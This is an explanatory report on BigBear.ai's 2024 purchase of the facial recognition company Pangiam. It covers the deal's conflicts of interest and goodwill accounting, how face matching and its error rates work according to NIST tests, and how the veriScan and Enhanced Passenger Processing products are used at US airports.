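# BigBear.ai's purchase of Pangiam and its facial recognition business

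## What BigBear.ai bought and what it cost

BigBear.ai is an American contractor that sells artificial intelligence software and the services of specialists who run it, mainly to US defense, intelligence and border agencies. On February 29, 2024, it bought Pangiam, a travel-security company that makes facial recognition products for airports and border crossings. Pangiam's customers included airlines, airports and US Customs and Border Protection (CBP).

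Face-matching software finds the face in a photograph and computes a list of numbers from it, called a template. Two photographs of the same person should yield similar templates, and the software reports a match when the similarity passes a threshold. In one-to-one matching, the software checks whether a face matches a single claimed identity, such as the one in a passport. In one-to-many matching, it searches for the face in a gallery, a stored set of face images or templates, without a claimed identity. A false match occurs when the software matches two different people, and a false non-match occurs when it fails to recognize the same person. A stricter threshold produces fewer false matches but more false non-matches.

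Pangiam owned two products of this kind. Trueface is matching software that can run either type of comparison. veriScan photographs a traveler, sends the image away for matching and shows the result to staff. Pangiam also had software for spotting threats in cargo and baggage scans.

### How Pangiam came together

AE Industrial Partners, a Florida private equity firm, formed Pangiam in the autumn of 2020. On October 30 that year, Pangiam bought Linkware, which wrote custom software for federal agencies and commercial clients, and PRE, which was building a network of industry partners around airports, seaports and land crossings. BigBear.ai set out this history in the *Definitive Proxy Statement* (2024) it sent to stockholders before they voted on the deal.

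Pangiam bought its facial recognition technology in 2021. On March 17 it agreed to buy veriScan, which Washington's airport authority had built, for $10.7 million. Its purchase of Trueface closed on May 28, though some accounts put it in June. Pangiam paid $18.8 million for Trueface, $12.4 million in cash and the rest in its own equity. It assigned $1.6 million of the price to Trueface's technology, $2.6 million to its dataset and $0.6 million to its customer relationships. It recorded almost all of the remainder, $14.0 million, as goodwill, the part of a purchase price that exceeds the value of everything the buyer can identify.

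Facial recognition was still a small business when BigBear.ai came along. Pangiam's revenue for the first nine months of 2023 broke down as follows.

| Type of revenue | Amount | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Services, mostly hourly work on government programs | $22.8 million | 77.6% |
| Professional services, such as installing and configuring products | $3.2 million | 11.0% |
| Software licenses, including Trueface and the cargo software | $2.1 million | 7.1% |
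| Online subscriptions, including veriScan | $1.2 million | 4.0% |
| Other | $0.1 million | 0.3% |

Licenses and subscriptions together came to about $3.3 million, some of it for reading cargo scans. Two customers supplied 77 percent of all revenue. Pangiam did its government work mostly as a subcontractor to larger firms. BigBear.ai was therefore buying a government services firm with a young software business, and the case for the deal depended on how much the software business might grow. BigBear.ai's managers used forecasts in which government revenue grew from $31.0 million in 2023 to $47.1 million in 2027, while commercial revenue, which covers the facial recognition and object-detection products, grew from $8.5 million to $90.4 million. These forecasts were more cautious than Pangiam's own, because BigBear.ai had already cut Pangiam's commercial forecasts for 2024 and 2025 to allow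 for late contract awards.

Pangiam lost $53.0 million in 2022 and $18.8 million in the first nine months of 2023. The 2022 loss included a $33.0 million goodwill impairment, an accounting charge a company takes when it judges an acquired business to be worth less than its value on the books. By the end of September 2023, Pangiam owed $72.1 million on a loan that AE Industrial had guaranteed and another $8.2 million to AE Industrial itself.

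### AE Industrial on both sides of the table

AE Industrial had also created the buyer, BigBear.ai, by combining two contractors, NuWave Solutions and PCI Strategic Management, in February 2021, according to Janes' *BigBear.ai nears becoming public company*. BigBear.ai joined the New York Stock Exchange that December by merging with GigCapital4, a listed shell company set up for that kind of merger. William Blair, the bank that advised BigBear.ai, called it an AE Industrial portfolio company in *BigBear has agreed to be acquired by GigCapital4*.

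AE Industrial still controlled BigBear.ai after the company went public. When BigBear.ai signed the deal to buy Pangiam on November 4, 2023, it disclosed in its filing, *Entry into a Material Definitive Agreement*, that AE Industrial and its affiliates owned a majority of both companies. Their stake in BigBear.ai was 65.1 percent on January 24, 2024.

This gave AE Industrial a different interest from BigBear.ai's other stockholders. If BigBear.ai overpaid, all its stockholders would bear the cost in proportion to their holdings, but AE Industrial would get much of the money back as the seller's controlling owner, while the others would get none.

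The *Definitive Proxy Statement* gives a dated account of the talks, and AE Industrial appears throughout. An AE Industrial representative introduced the two chief executives, Amanda Long of BigBear.ai and Kevin McAleenan of Pangiam, by email in December 2022. Long studied Pangiam over the winter and turned it down on March 2, 2023, partly because her team thought the proposed valuation was too high. On July 27, Kirk Konert, an AE Industrial managing partner who sat on BigBear.ai's board, asked her whether she would reconsider. The exclusivity restrictions in Pangiam's sale process had just expired, which suggests that another bidder had held exclusive talks without reaching a deal. BigBear.ai offered between $55 million and $70 million. Pangiam asked for $75 million, much of it in convertible notes, a form of debt that can turn into stock. They settled on $70 million, all in stock.

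Because of the conflict, BigBear.ai's board excluded three directors from the discussion: Konert; Jeffrey Hart, also an AE Industrial partner; and Pamela Braden, who advised AE Industrial and sat with Konert on the seller's board. The board then gave the decision to a special committee of seven. The committee hired the accounting firm EY to judge whether the price was fair and approved the deal on October 31, 2023, with Long abstaining.

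These ordinary safeguards have some value, but the committee had closer ties to AE Industrial than its purpose called for. Its chair, Peter Cannito, and another member, Paul Fulchino, were AE Industrial "operating partners", outside consultants whom the firm pays a fixed quarterly stipend. BigBear.ai disclosed this but still classed both men as disinterested, saying that neither had consulted on Pangiam or had a material interest in it. With Long abstaining, that left four votes from people who neither received a stipend from AE Industrial nor ran the company.

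EY disclosed two ties of its own. It had done financial and tax checks for AE Industrial when the firm bought Pangiam's businesses in 2020, and it was advising a BigBear.ai affiliate at the time. EY valued Pangiam at $105 million to $147 million, well above the price, but $32 million to $55 million of that was savings that BigBear.ai's managers expected from combining the companies. Without those savings, the range was $73 million to $92 million, still just above the price. EY did not verify the forecasts behind these figures, but it discounted the commercial forecasts at 30 to 35 percent a year, compared with 11.5 to 12.5 percent for the government work. Appraisers use higher rates for income that is less certain.

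The stockholder vote was the last safeguard, but it was a weak one. New York Stock Exchange rules required the vote because the new shares would exceed 20 percent of those outstanding. Approval required only a simple majority of the shares represented at the meeting, which AE Industrial could supply alone. The merger agreement did not require a separate vote by the other stockholders.

### How $70 million became $210.8 million

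The $70 million was an enterprise value, a price for the business free of cash and debt. The two sides converted it into stock at $1.3439 a share, the average market price over the 20 trading days before signing. This fixed the number of shares, apart from later adjustments, but their value could still change before they changed hands.

BigBear.ai issued 61,838,072 shares to the seller at closing, according to its 2024 *Form 10-K*, the annual report it filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission. The shares were worth about $83.1 million at the agreed share price. This exceeded the $70 million purchase price because BigBear.ai also paid for items such as the $13.9 million of cash in Pangiam's accounts. But accounting rules require a buyer to record stock at its value on the closing date, when the market price had risen to about $3.36 a share and the shares were worth $207.8 million.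 BigBear.ai had also held back $3.0 million for final adjustments, which it settled that July with another 2.1 million shares. This brought the recorded cost to $210.8 million.

Pangiam's identifiable assets, less its liabilities, came to $55.4 million. The largest were customer relationships at $21.7 million and technology at $14.8 million. BigBear.ai recorded the remaining $155.4 million of the purchase price as goodwill. If its stock had still traded at $1.3439 on closing day, goodwill would have been about $31 million. About $125 million of the goodwill therefore reflects only the rise in BigBear.ai's share price between November and February.

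The share price then fell, and on March 31, a month after closing, BigBear.ai wrote off $85.0 million of goodwill. It cited the fall in its share price since the purchase as the reason for running an impairment test, which compares what a business unit is worth with its value on the books. BigBear.ai treats its entire operations as one unit, so the test covered the whole company. Before the write-off, the books carried $204.8 million of goodwill, most of it from Pangiam and recorded at $3.36 a share, but the stock was now trading below that price. BigBear.ai's estimate of the company's value supported only $119.8 million of goodwill, so it wrote off the difference. On June 28 the stock closed at $1.51.

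None of this required new information about Trueface or veriScan. If BigBear.ai's stock had stayed flat from signing to the end of March, the company would have bought the same software with the same number of shares, and most of the goodwill it wrote off would never have existed. Pangiam's $33.0 million charge against its own goodwill in 2022 is better evidence about the business, because BigBear.ai's share price did not affect it.

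The charge used no cash, but the purchase diluted BigBear.ai's other stockholders. The company had 157.6 million shares outstanding in January 2024. It issued another 61.8 million to the seller, or about 28 percent of the enlarged total, not counting shares that warrant holders bought in the same quarter. On the same basis, AE Industrial's combined stake rose from 65 to about 75 percent.

BigBear.ai signed the agreement to buy Pangiam on November 4, 2023 and completed the purchase on February 29, 2024. Its *Form 8-K* (2024) records that it issued a press release the following day, which is probably why some pages date the deal to March 1.

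### What Pangiam added

Pangiam brought in $38.7 million of revenue over the last ten months of 2024. BigBear.ai's total revenue for the year was about $158 million, so the rest of the company brought in about $119 million. That was roughly 23 percent less than the $155 million or so it brought in during 2023, without Pangiam. The purchase hid this decline because Pangiam's revenue made the total rise slightly.

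BigBear.ai also published figures that treat the two companies as combined since January 2023, which avoids the distortion. On that basis, revenue fell 16 percent, from $195.8 million to $164.4 million. Some of the decline may have been deliberate. In *BigBear.ai Announces Close of Pangiam Acquisition* (2024), Long spoke of winding down contracts that did not meet the company's objectives.

Pangiam's own revenue grew from an average of $3.3 million a month in the first nine months of 2023 to about $3.9 million a month after the purchase. That pace was close to the $45.8 million that BigBear.ai's managers had forecast for all of 2024. Their forecasts for later years were more demanding, at $72.6 million in 2025 and $105.1 million in 2026, with nearly all of the increase coming from commercial products.

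Outsiders cannot easily check whether that growth happened, because BigBear.ai reports its results as a single segment and does not disclose biometrics revenue separately. The $38.7 million covers all of Pangiam, including the hourly government work that made up most of its sales before the deal. The nine-month breakdown from 2023 is still the clearest public evidence of how much the face-matching products earn.

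BigBear.ai also attributed a net loss of $82.6 million to Pangiam for those ten months. That loss must include the $85.0 million impairment, because a business with $38.7 million of revenue could hardly lose that much from its operations.

### Later charges and the company's finances

Because BigBear.ai has a single reporting unit, later write-downs are hard to attribute to Pangiam. In the third quarter of 2024, the company lowered its long-term forecasts because the expected timing of revenue from "one of our higher growth products," which it did not name, had changed. It tested its goodwill again and found no impairment, but its estimated value roughly equaled its book value. The test used a discount rate of 12.0 percent, down from 30.7 percent in the March test. The lower rate makes the same future income worth far more today, so it contributed a good deal to the result.

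Net losses are an even poorer guide, because BigBear.ai has issued warrants and convertible notes whose value moves with its stock, and it books a loss on them when the stock rises. In 2024 it recorded about $119 million in these paper losses, more than the Pangiam impairment. BigBear.ai had also accounted for the notes incorrectly, an error unrelated to the acquisition. In its *Form 10-K* for 2024, it restated its 2022 and 2023 accounts to correct the error and admitted a material weakness in its financial controls.

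BigBear.ai is no longer as short of cash as it was in 2023, when its managers advised against a deferred cash payment for Pangiam because the company had too little. In its *Form 10-K* for 2025, BigBear.ai reported $461.5 million in cash and securities at the end of that year, up from $50.1 million a year earlier, and said that it had since cut its debt to $17.7 million. Much of this improvement came from issuing new shares, which further diluted existing stockholders. The company had 476 million shares in February 2026, about three times as many as before the Pangiam deal.

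BigBear.ai has spent some of the money on other businesses. On December 31, 2025, it announced that it had completed the purchase of Ask Sage, which gives defense and intelligence staff access to generative AI models, and called the product "a central pillar" of its technology. In January 2026, it bought the assets of CargoSeer, whose software examines cargo scans for customs agencies. The company now places facial recognition under "digital identity" within its travel and trade work.

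Pangiam's influence on who runs BigBear.ai has been large relative to its share of revenue. Its chief executive, McAleenan, had been commissioner of CBP and then acting secretary of homeland security in 2019. Critics of border surveillance object to such moves between the agency and its suppliers. When the purchase closed, BigBear.ai made him president and gave him the job of combining the two companies. He succeeded Long as chief executive in January 2025.

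## How the face matching works and how often it errs

Trueface and its competitors match faces in much the same way, but some make far more errors than others. The error rate also depends on the photos, the threshold and the size of the gallery, so an accuracy figure means little without those details. The most complete public figures come from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government laboratory that tests algorithms on photos their developers never see.

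### From photo to match

A camera at a border or boarding gate often captures bystanders as well as the traveler, so the software has to find every face and select one, usually the largest and most central. Sometimes it selects the wrong one. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2021), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*, tested one-to-many searches and examined the highest-scoring false matches. In six of them, the software had selected a face printed on a T-shirt, either Bob Marley's or Che Guevara's.

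The software then locates landmarks such as the corners of the eyes and mouth, and rotates and scales the image to put them in standard positions. An early version of Trueface located 68 points on each face, according to Biometric Update's *TrueFace.AI introduces its facial recognition API with picture attack detection*. Alignment cannot restore parts of the face that the camera missed, such as the eyes of a tall person whose head is partly out of the frame.

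Next, a neural network trained on many photos of faces turns the aligned image into a template. The version of Trueface that NIST tested in 2021 took about a third of a second to produce a 2,000-byte template. Each developer's network produces its own kind of template, which other companies' software can't read, so customers who switch suppliers have to compute every template again from the original photos.

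Comparing templates is much faster than making them. On a single processor core, Trueface searched 1.6 million templates in about 0.3 seconds and 12 million in 2.7 seconds. Each comparison gives a similarity score. A poor photo of the right person can score below the match threshold, so a failed match at an airport normally leads to a document check.

Matching alone cannot tell a live face from a picture of one, so Trueface offered a liveness check, which looks for signs that someone is holding a photo up to the camera. The company first developed its technology in 2014 for smart homes but found that customers mostly wanted it for security, where this kind of fraud matters more. NIST's matching tests do not cover liveness, so a good result in them does not show that the check works. The check matters most at unattended machines, since staff at a gate would probably notice a passenger holding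 up a photo.

### Thresholds and gallery size

A strict threshold can make an algorithm miss many correct matches. With good photos and no threshold, the best algorithms that Grother and colleagues tested put the right person first in all but about 0.1 percent of searches, even in a gallery of 12 million people. With a threshold strict enough that only one in 1,000 searches for someone outside the gallery would produce a false match, the two best algorithms missed the right person in 3 to 5 percent of searches, and the other leading ones did so in more than 8 percent.

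Large galleries need strict thresholds because every additional person is another chance of a false match. Let f be the false match rate for a single comparison. For someone whose own photo is not among the N people in the gallery, the chance of at least one false match is:

1 − (1 − f)^N

If the system wrongly matches two different people once in a million comparisons, comparing one face with a gallery of 300 people on a flight has a 0.03 percent chance of producing at least one false match. That chance rises to about 3 percent for a gallery of 30,000 people and 99.995 percent for ten million. To keep it at 0.03 percent in a gallery of ten million, the error rate would have to be about three in 100 billion comparisons.

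Algorithms can make false matches very rare, but they then miss more of the people they should recognize. In a test with 12 million people, Grother and colleagues calculated that one false match in every 400 searches corresponds to about one error in five billion comparisons. When the match threshold was raised beyond that point, even the two best algorithms missed rapidly more people, because some lookalikes and twins scored as high as old or poor photos of the right person.

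The formula assumes that the comparisons are independent and that each has the same chance of error. Neither assumption is quite true, because some people resemble many others and a flight may carry whole families. Still, if the average rate is right for the gallery, the chance of a false match cannot exceed N times f, so 0.03 percent is effectively a ceiling for the average search of that flight. That ceiling does not apply to a passenger whose identical twin is on board. The algorithms NIST tested nearly always ranked the twin first, often with a score above even strict thresholds.

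Face matching suits boarding better than many other uses because an airline knows who should be on a flight, so the software needs to search only a few hundred photos. When NIST simulated boarding with 29 algorithms, the best seven identified at least 99.5 percent of passengers on the first attempt, with one stored photo per person. NIST also looked at airport security lines, where the software might have to search 100 times as many photos.

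### How accurate Trueface is

Trueface first entered NIST's one-to-many test in January 2021, a few months before Pangiam bought it. The most detailed results come from searches of a gallery of 3.07 million police mugshots, using newer photos of the same people. The table gives the share of searches in which the software missed the right person. The strict threshold allows a false match in one of every 1,000 searches for people who aren't in the gallery. The last column shows an algorithm from the Japanese company NEC, which supplied CBP's matching software, according to Defense Daily.

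| Time between photos | Trueface, no threshold | Trueface, strict threshold | NEC, strict threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2 years | 0.43% | 2.00% | 0.56% |
| 4 to 6 years | 0.61% | 5.04% | 0.91% |
| 8 to 10 years | 0.73% | 9.04% | 1.19% |
| 14 to 18 years | 0.99% | 17.92% | 2.09% |

Trueface ranked 26th of about 100 algorithms on the most recent photos, which is respectable for a small company. But with the strict threshold, it missed three to nine times as many people as NEC's algorithm, which was two years older. The gap widened as the photos aged, which matters for travel because a US adult's passport photo can be ten years old. A search limited to one flight's passengers could use a much looser threshold, so Trueface would miss fewer people than the third column shows.

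In 2021, Pangiam claimed to rank among the top three Western companies at matching photos from visa kiosks. The claim goes back to a blog post by Cyrus Behroozi, a Trueface developer, which Biometric Update covered in *Trueface among Western facial recognition accuracy leaders with high scores*. Trueface had come 15th of 133 algorithms on kiosk photos and 16th of 189 on side views of faces. Trueface compiled the ranking of Western companies itself, and this ranking left out many of the strongest competitors, several of them Chinese.

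The kiosk test was unusually hard. Its photos came from border kiosks for registered travelers and weren't meant for face recognition. The camera sat above a touchscreen, so many people were looking down, some by more than 45 degrees, and the frame cut off part of some faces. The best algorithm in the March 2021 results, from Hengrui AI Technology, ranked the wrong person first or found nobody in 5.7 percent of kiosk searches. It did so in 0.2 percent of searches that used photos from staffed immigration lanes and the same gallery of 1.6 million people.

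NEC's algorithm came 45th on the kiosk photos, well behind Trueface. Trueface was therefore strong on badly posed faces, but it trailed on ordinary frontal photos. Boarding cameras mostly photograph cooperative people from the front, so the mugshot results are more relevant to them, though mugshots still differ from airport photos.

Pangiam released a new Trueface model, TFV6, which it said was 24 percent more accurate than its predecessor on masked faces in NIST's tests, according to Biometric Update's *Trueface overhauls face biometrics SDK*. Without the underlying error rates, that percentage does not show how many people the software would miss. Biometric Update's *Cubox tops NIST face biometrics test for visa kiosks* reported that in October 2021 Trueface ranked third for matching speed in the one-to-many test, while Cubox led on kiosk photos.

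Pangiam's last known result in NIST accuracy testing dates from June 2023, before BigBear.ai agreed to buy the company. Biometric Update's *US facial recognition developers jockey for position in NIST accuracy testing* listed Pangiam among the leading American developers in one-to-one matching, somewhere in the top several dozen worldwide. The press has not covered any newer entry from Pangiam or BigBear.ai, although NIST may have tested one.

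Competitors have since reported strong results. ROC (2025), an American developer, said that it led Western companies at searching 1.6 million people with photos from kiosks and immigration lanes, the same kind of test behind Pangiam's claim. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) said that it ranked first in most of NIST's one-to-many scenarios, including photos taken at the border. ROC also did well in the one-to-one update of March 2026, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*. NIST scores one version of an algorithm at a time, so old results are a poor guide to how Trueface compares now. Slides by Grother, covering tests up to 2026, describe broad gains in accuracy and list the continued use of old algorithms as a risk. A customer would need results for the version of Trueface that BigBear.ai sells today.

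### Differences between groups of people

An average error rate can hide large differences between groups. NIST's *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (2019) examined how errors varied with age, sex and race across 189 algorithms. In one-to-one matching, many falsely matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces. Some one-to-many algorithms had no such gap, and they were among the most accurate. The tested software dates from 2019 or earlier, and the algorithms varied too widely for these results to show how Trueface performs.

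If the false match rate for one group is ten in a million instead of one in a million, the formula gives a 0.3 percent chance of a false match in a gallery of 300 passengers on a flight, up from 0.03 percent. In a gallery of 30,000, the chance rises from 3 to 26 percent. Software mostly confuses people with others of the same sex and similar age and ancestry, so the higher rate applies in full only when most of the gallery belongs to the same group. That is more likely on a flight to Seoul or Lagos than on one with passengers from all over the world.

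A stricter threshold would lower the group's false match rate, but it would also cause more false non-matches for everyone. An agency that sets its threshold by the average rate may therefore accept many more errors for some travelers than it intended.

### Results at airports

The main field results come from CBP's Traveler Verification Service (TVS), which compares passengers' photos with government photos. These results measure NEC's algorithm together with CBP's cameras, networks and staff, and none measures Trueface. They are still useful for judging Pangiam's products because any system that photographs passengers at a gate faces similar problems.

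The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general examined an early trial of TVS at nine airports in *Progress Made, but CBP Faces Challenges Implementing a Biometric Capability to Track* (2018). Between August and December 2017, TVS matched 98 percent of passengers with both a gate photo and a gallery photo, but it confirmed the identities of only 85 percent of all passengers in the trial. The audit went to Kevin McAleenan, who then headed CBP and later became chief executive of Pangiam.

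Most of the difference came from passengers whom the cameras never photographed, and a better algorithm would not have helped them. CBP relied on wireless networks that slowed when airports were busy. At Washington Dulles, one camera needed five restarts during a single flight, and more than 40 passengers boarded without a face match. In Atlanta, an airline stopped the matching early to avoid a delay, and about 120 people boarded without it. The share of passengers without a photo rose from 5 percent in September to nearly 15 percent in December.

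CBP reported that TVS took less than a second to match a photo, but DHS OIG timed the whole process, from taking the photo to showing an officer the result, at an average of six seconds. Airline staff generally found that acceptable.

Some passengers were much harder to match than others. People under 29 made up about 18 percent of passengers but 36 percent of failed matches, and those over 70 made up 4 percent of passengers but 10 percent of failures. Much of the problem came from the gallery of stored photos. CBP partly blamed old photos, since faces change between a passport application and a flight. US citizens were up to six times as likely as foreigners to fail to match, largely because the government had fewer photos of them. These errors are false non-matches, unlike the racial gaps in NIST's study.

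In December 2017, CBP counted false matches for 0.03 percent of passengers and false non-matches for 0.5 percent. The false match rate equals the result for the 300-person flight above but isn't comparable to it, because the formula describes people without a photo in the gallery and nearly all these passengers had one. The false non-match rate is hard to reconcile with the 1.9 percent of photographed passengers whom TVS failed to match that month. CBP may have attributed the other failures to something besides the algorithm, but the audit gives no explanation. CBP's false match and false non-match rates exclude children under 14 and people over 79.

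The match rate held up as CBP expanded the program. By the end of September 2018, more than two million passengers on over 15,000 flights had used it, with an average match rate of 98 percent, according to Homeland Security figures that Defense Daily reported. But even a small miss rate creates a lot of work at an airport. If 2 percent of 46,600 passengers fail to match, staff have to check 932 by hand. At the 99.5 percent match rate that the best algorithms reached in NIST's simulation, they would check 233. At the trial's overall rate of 85 percent, 6,990 passengers would go without a face match.

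Problems with the cameras continued after the trial. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, later reported that testers saw cameras malfunction during boarding at all three airports they visited, according to HSToday. CBP checked performance by sampling two flights per airport each week, so it could not immediately tell when an airport fell below the target of photographing 97 percent of passengers.

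## How the products are used at airports and borders

Airports use veriScan mainly to photograph passengers leaving the United States and US citizens coming home. CBP's Traveler Verification Service (TVS) matches the photos in both cases. BigBear.ai also sells Pangiam's baggage-screening software, which doesn't use facial recognition.

### The law behind the demand

In 1996, Congress first ordered a system to record when foreign nationals arrive and depart, and later laws required it to use biometrics. The Department of Homeland Security began collecting fingerprints and photographs from arriving visitors in 2004. Recording departures proved much harder because American airports generally have no secure exit area where officers could inspect travelers.

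U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Collection of Biometric Data From Aliens Upon Entry to and Departure* (2025) sets the current rules. The regulation was published on October 27, 2025 and took effect on December 26. It allows the Department of Homeland Security to photograph any foreign national who enters or leaves the United States, including permanent residents. The old regulations exempted some groups, including children under 14 and people over 79, and limited exit programs to pilots at 15 airports and seaports. US citizens may still decline the photo.

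The mandate applies to the government, not to airlines. In 2008 the department proposed making airlines and shipping companies collect biometrics from departing foreigners, but it later withdrew the proposal. CBP now offers airlines and airports access to TVS, and those that accept choose and pay for the cameras. veriScan's natural customers at departure gates are therefore airports and airlines, which can choose not to buy it.

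CBP planned to use face matching for 97 percent of departing air travelers by 2024 but missed the target. In a 2025 rule, it estimated it would need another three to five years to finish the system at commercial airports and seaports. By October 2026, CBP used face matching for arrivals at every US airport with international flights but for departures at only 66 airports, according to McConvey's *CBP face biometrics reach 1B travelers checked in 25 years since 9/11* (2026). The remaining airports are possible customers for veriScan, though many of them probably have few international departures.

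Airlines have reasons to take part. They must already check that each passport belongs to the person carrying it, and a TVS match does this for them. Some also let the match replace the boarding pass. Speed is a weaker reason. BigBear.ai says veriScan lets airlines board faster, but CBP's timing study in August 2021 found that face matching slowed boarding slightly, by no more than about six seconds per passenger. CBP thinks pandemic restrictions may have distorted the result and that the process may since have become faster, but all the savings it could put a dollar value on came from arrivals.

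### A passenger leaving the country

Before passengers reach the gate for a flight from Denver to Europe, the airline sends CBP the passenger list. CBP gathers the photos it already has of them from passports, visas, immigration applications and earlier border inspections. TVS stores templates of these photos as the gallery for that flight.

At the gate, veriScan sends the passenger's photo over an encrypted connection to TVS, which searches the flight's gallery and returns a result to the airline's staff. If there is a match, the passenger boards.

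If there is no match, the gate agent checks the passport by hand. CBP does not usually have officers at the gate, but its outbound enforcement team gets an alert on a mobile device and may inspect the passenger. The agent can also call the team. If the officers find nothing of concern, they let the passenger board. CBP says it expects no delays from failed matches, but it admits in the same document that mismatches have improperly delayed some travelers.

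CBP has used NEC's algorithm to match faces in this process; BigBear.ai's software does not do the matching. Biometric Update's *Pilot project tests NEC’s NeoFace Express for biometric exit* described an early trial at Washington Dulles in which NEC supplied both the camera at the gate and the matching software in the cloud. Whatever algorithm TVS uses today, it processes photos from every supplier's cameras, so the same photo should produce the same result regardless of which camera sent it.

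BigBear.ai can still affect the outcome through the quality of the photo, the reliability of the equipment and how easily staff can use it. These matter a good deal, since far more passengers in CBP's 2017 trial went unconfirmed because of missing photos than because of failed matches. But many companies can supply these things. In a 45-day pilot, Philadelphia's airport compared veriScan, then still the Washington airport authority's product, with systems from NEC and the aviation technology company SITA. CBP handled the matching for all three, Defense Daily reported.

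Trueface has no evident role in any of this. In its account of the Denver installation, BigBear.ai says veriScan captures the image and sends it to CBP, and does not mention Trueface. Trueface is more likely to be used in a cargo-tracking application in Panama, which BigBear.ai developed with a local company, International Shipping Compliance. According to CIO Influence, the application uses biometrics to link drivers and their trucks to particular containers and security seals. It works outside CBP's service, so it needs its own matching software. Trueface would be an obvious choice, but the announcement did not name it.

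Pangiam paid more for Trueface than for veriScan, but veriScan is the product with the well-documented airport deployments, and it relies on another party's facial matching. These facts affect how one values BigBear.ai's 2024 purchase of Pangiam.

### A US citizen coming home

Returning citizens may encounter veriScan through Enhanced Passenger Processing (EPP), a CBP program that identifies them by face before they reach an officer. The traveler stands in front of a tablet-sized screen with a camera that takes a photo automatically. The system compares this photo with ones the government already has, such as the traveler's passport photo. It also confirms citizenship, checks law enforcement records and creates a record of the border crossing, according to the Star Tribune's *New facial recognition technology aims to get travelers through customs faster*. The system then clears the traveler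 or refers them to an officer. Foreign nationals cannot use EPP.

CBP says that EPP cut the average processing time for a citizen from 60 seconds to 10. At those rates, 300 travelers spread evenly over ten stations would take five minutes to process instead of 30. BigBear.ai repeated CBP's figures in its October 2025 announcement about Chicago O'Hare, *BigBear.ai’s Biometric System Helps Secure and Speed Up International Travel*, and correctly attributed them to CBP's nationwide program. They are averages for a program with several suppliers, not results from a test of veriScan.

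The time travelers spend in line is harder to pin down, and the published figures differ widely:

| Where | Reported cut in citizens' waiting time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago O'Hare | 74% | CBP, in Passenger Terminal Today, May 2025 |
| Orlando | About 60% | Airport spokesperson, in the Washington Examiner's *Air travel’s future* (2026) |
| Charlotte | 46%, from 16 minutes to 8.63 | CBP data, in Charlotte Douglas International Airport's *CLT Tests Enhanced Passenger Processing Cuts Customs Wait Times* |
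| National average | 25% | CBP, quoted by San Francisco's airport, SFO |

The national average is the safest guide, since airports with striking results have more reason to advertise them. Orlando's figure isn't evidence for veriScan, because the airport uses equipment from iProov, a British competitor. Charlotte's figures are the closest to a field result for BigBear.ai, which lists the airport among its sites. Average waits there also fell for foreign nationals, from 22 minutes to 14.33, presumably because officers had fewer citizens to process. The airport advertised a reduction of "up to 51%" for citizens, somewhat more than its averages imply.

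None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the cameras, because waiting times also depend on how many officers are on duty and how many flights land at once. Shorter waits in a quiet month can be wrongly credited to the technology. To measure veriScan's contribution, CBP would have to compare it with another supplier's equipment under similar conditions and count how often each one sends a citizen to an officer unnecessarily.

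### Where veriScan is in use

BigBear.ai has announced the following deployments since it bought Pangiam.

| Announced | Sites | Use |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Denver, 14 international gates | Departures |
| June 2025 | Charlotte, Chicago O'Hare, Dallas Fort Worth, Denver, Montreal, Seattle, two terminals at New York's JFK, two at Los Angeles, Cross Border Xpress and Vancouver's port authority | EPP |
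| September 2025 | Nashville | EPP |
| October 2025 | Chicago O'Hare | EPP |

The Denver system serves 13 airlines. In *BigBear.ai Implements Biometric Boarding Solutions for Denver International Airport*, the company said the system had affected boarding for more than 46,600 passengers, but did not give the period. It also said veriScan had processed over 28 million passengers since 2018. That total includes the years when Washington's airport authority owned the product.

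SecurityInfoWatch's *BigBear.ai deploys Enhanced Passenger Processing biometrics at major ports internationally* (June 2025) listed a dozen deployment sites. The list covers ten places because it counts terminals at JFK and Los Angeles separately. One is Cross Border Xpress, a pedestrian bridge between San Diego and Tijuana's airport. Others are Montreal's airport and Vancouver's cruise terminal, where American officers inspect travelers before they leave Canada.

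The June list included Charlotte, Dallas Fort Worth, Denver and Seattle. CBP was already testing EPP at those four airports in early 2025, according to Charlotte Douglas International Airport's *CLT Tests Enhanced Primary Processing Cuts Customs Wait Times*. O'Hare was also on the list, and CBP had described EPP at the airport in May. BigBear.ai then announced its O'Hare deployment in October, so adding up the press releases would count O'Hare twice. Nashville was a new addition, according to Biometric Update's *BigBear.ai biometric boarding expands further into US*.

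CBP has since greatly expanded the program. In August 2026, the Washington Examiner reported that EPP was at 33 airports, though its wording leaves unclear whether that total includes nine seaports. The nine airports BigBear.ai had named by the end of 2025 would be a little over a quarter of 33. The company may have added others without announcing them, but the program's growth alone doesn't show that it did.

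It is also unclear who pays for the EPP equipment. Under the 2025 rule, the airline or airport pays for the cameras at departure gates. The rule describes the cameras used for arrivals as CBP's own, but BigBear.ai presented the O'Hare deployment as a collaboration with the city's aviation department and did not say who bought the equipment. This affects how BigBear.ai can grow, because the company has to win airports one at a time if they pay, whereas a single contract could add or remove many sites at once if CBP pays.

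### Software that looks for threats in bags

Pangiam Threat Detection is software that checks cabin bags rather than faces. BigBear.ai's product page, *Pangiam® Threat Detection*, gives its former name as Project Dartmouth and describes it as support for security staff. A scanner makes a three-dimensional image of the bag by computed tomography (CT), as in hospital CT scans. The software analyzes the image within moments and flags items that may be prohibited, so that a screener can look more closely or open the bag. As with match thresholds, a more sensitive setting misses fewer weapons but raises more false alarms.

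BigBear.ai does not make scanners, so its software has to work with other companies' machines. In August 2025 it announced in *BigBear.ai and Smiths Detection Complete Testing and Integration* that the software now worked with the HI-SCAN 6040 CTiX, a checkpoint scanner from Smiths Detection, a large British manufacturer. It said several international airports were trying out the combination, but it did not name them or publish results. The partnership gives BigBear.ai a way to reach airports that already own the scanner, but it is little evidence of how well the software finds weapons.

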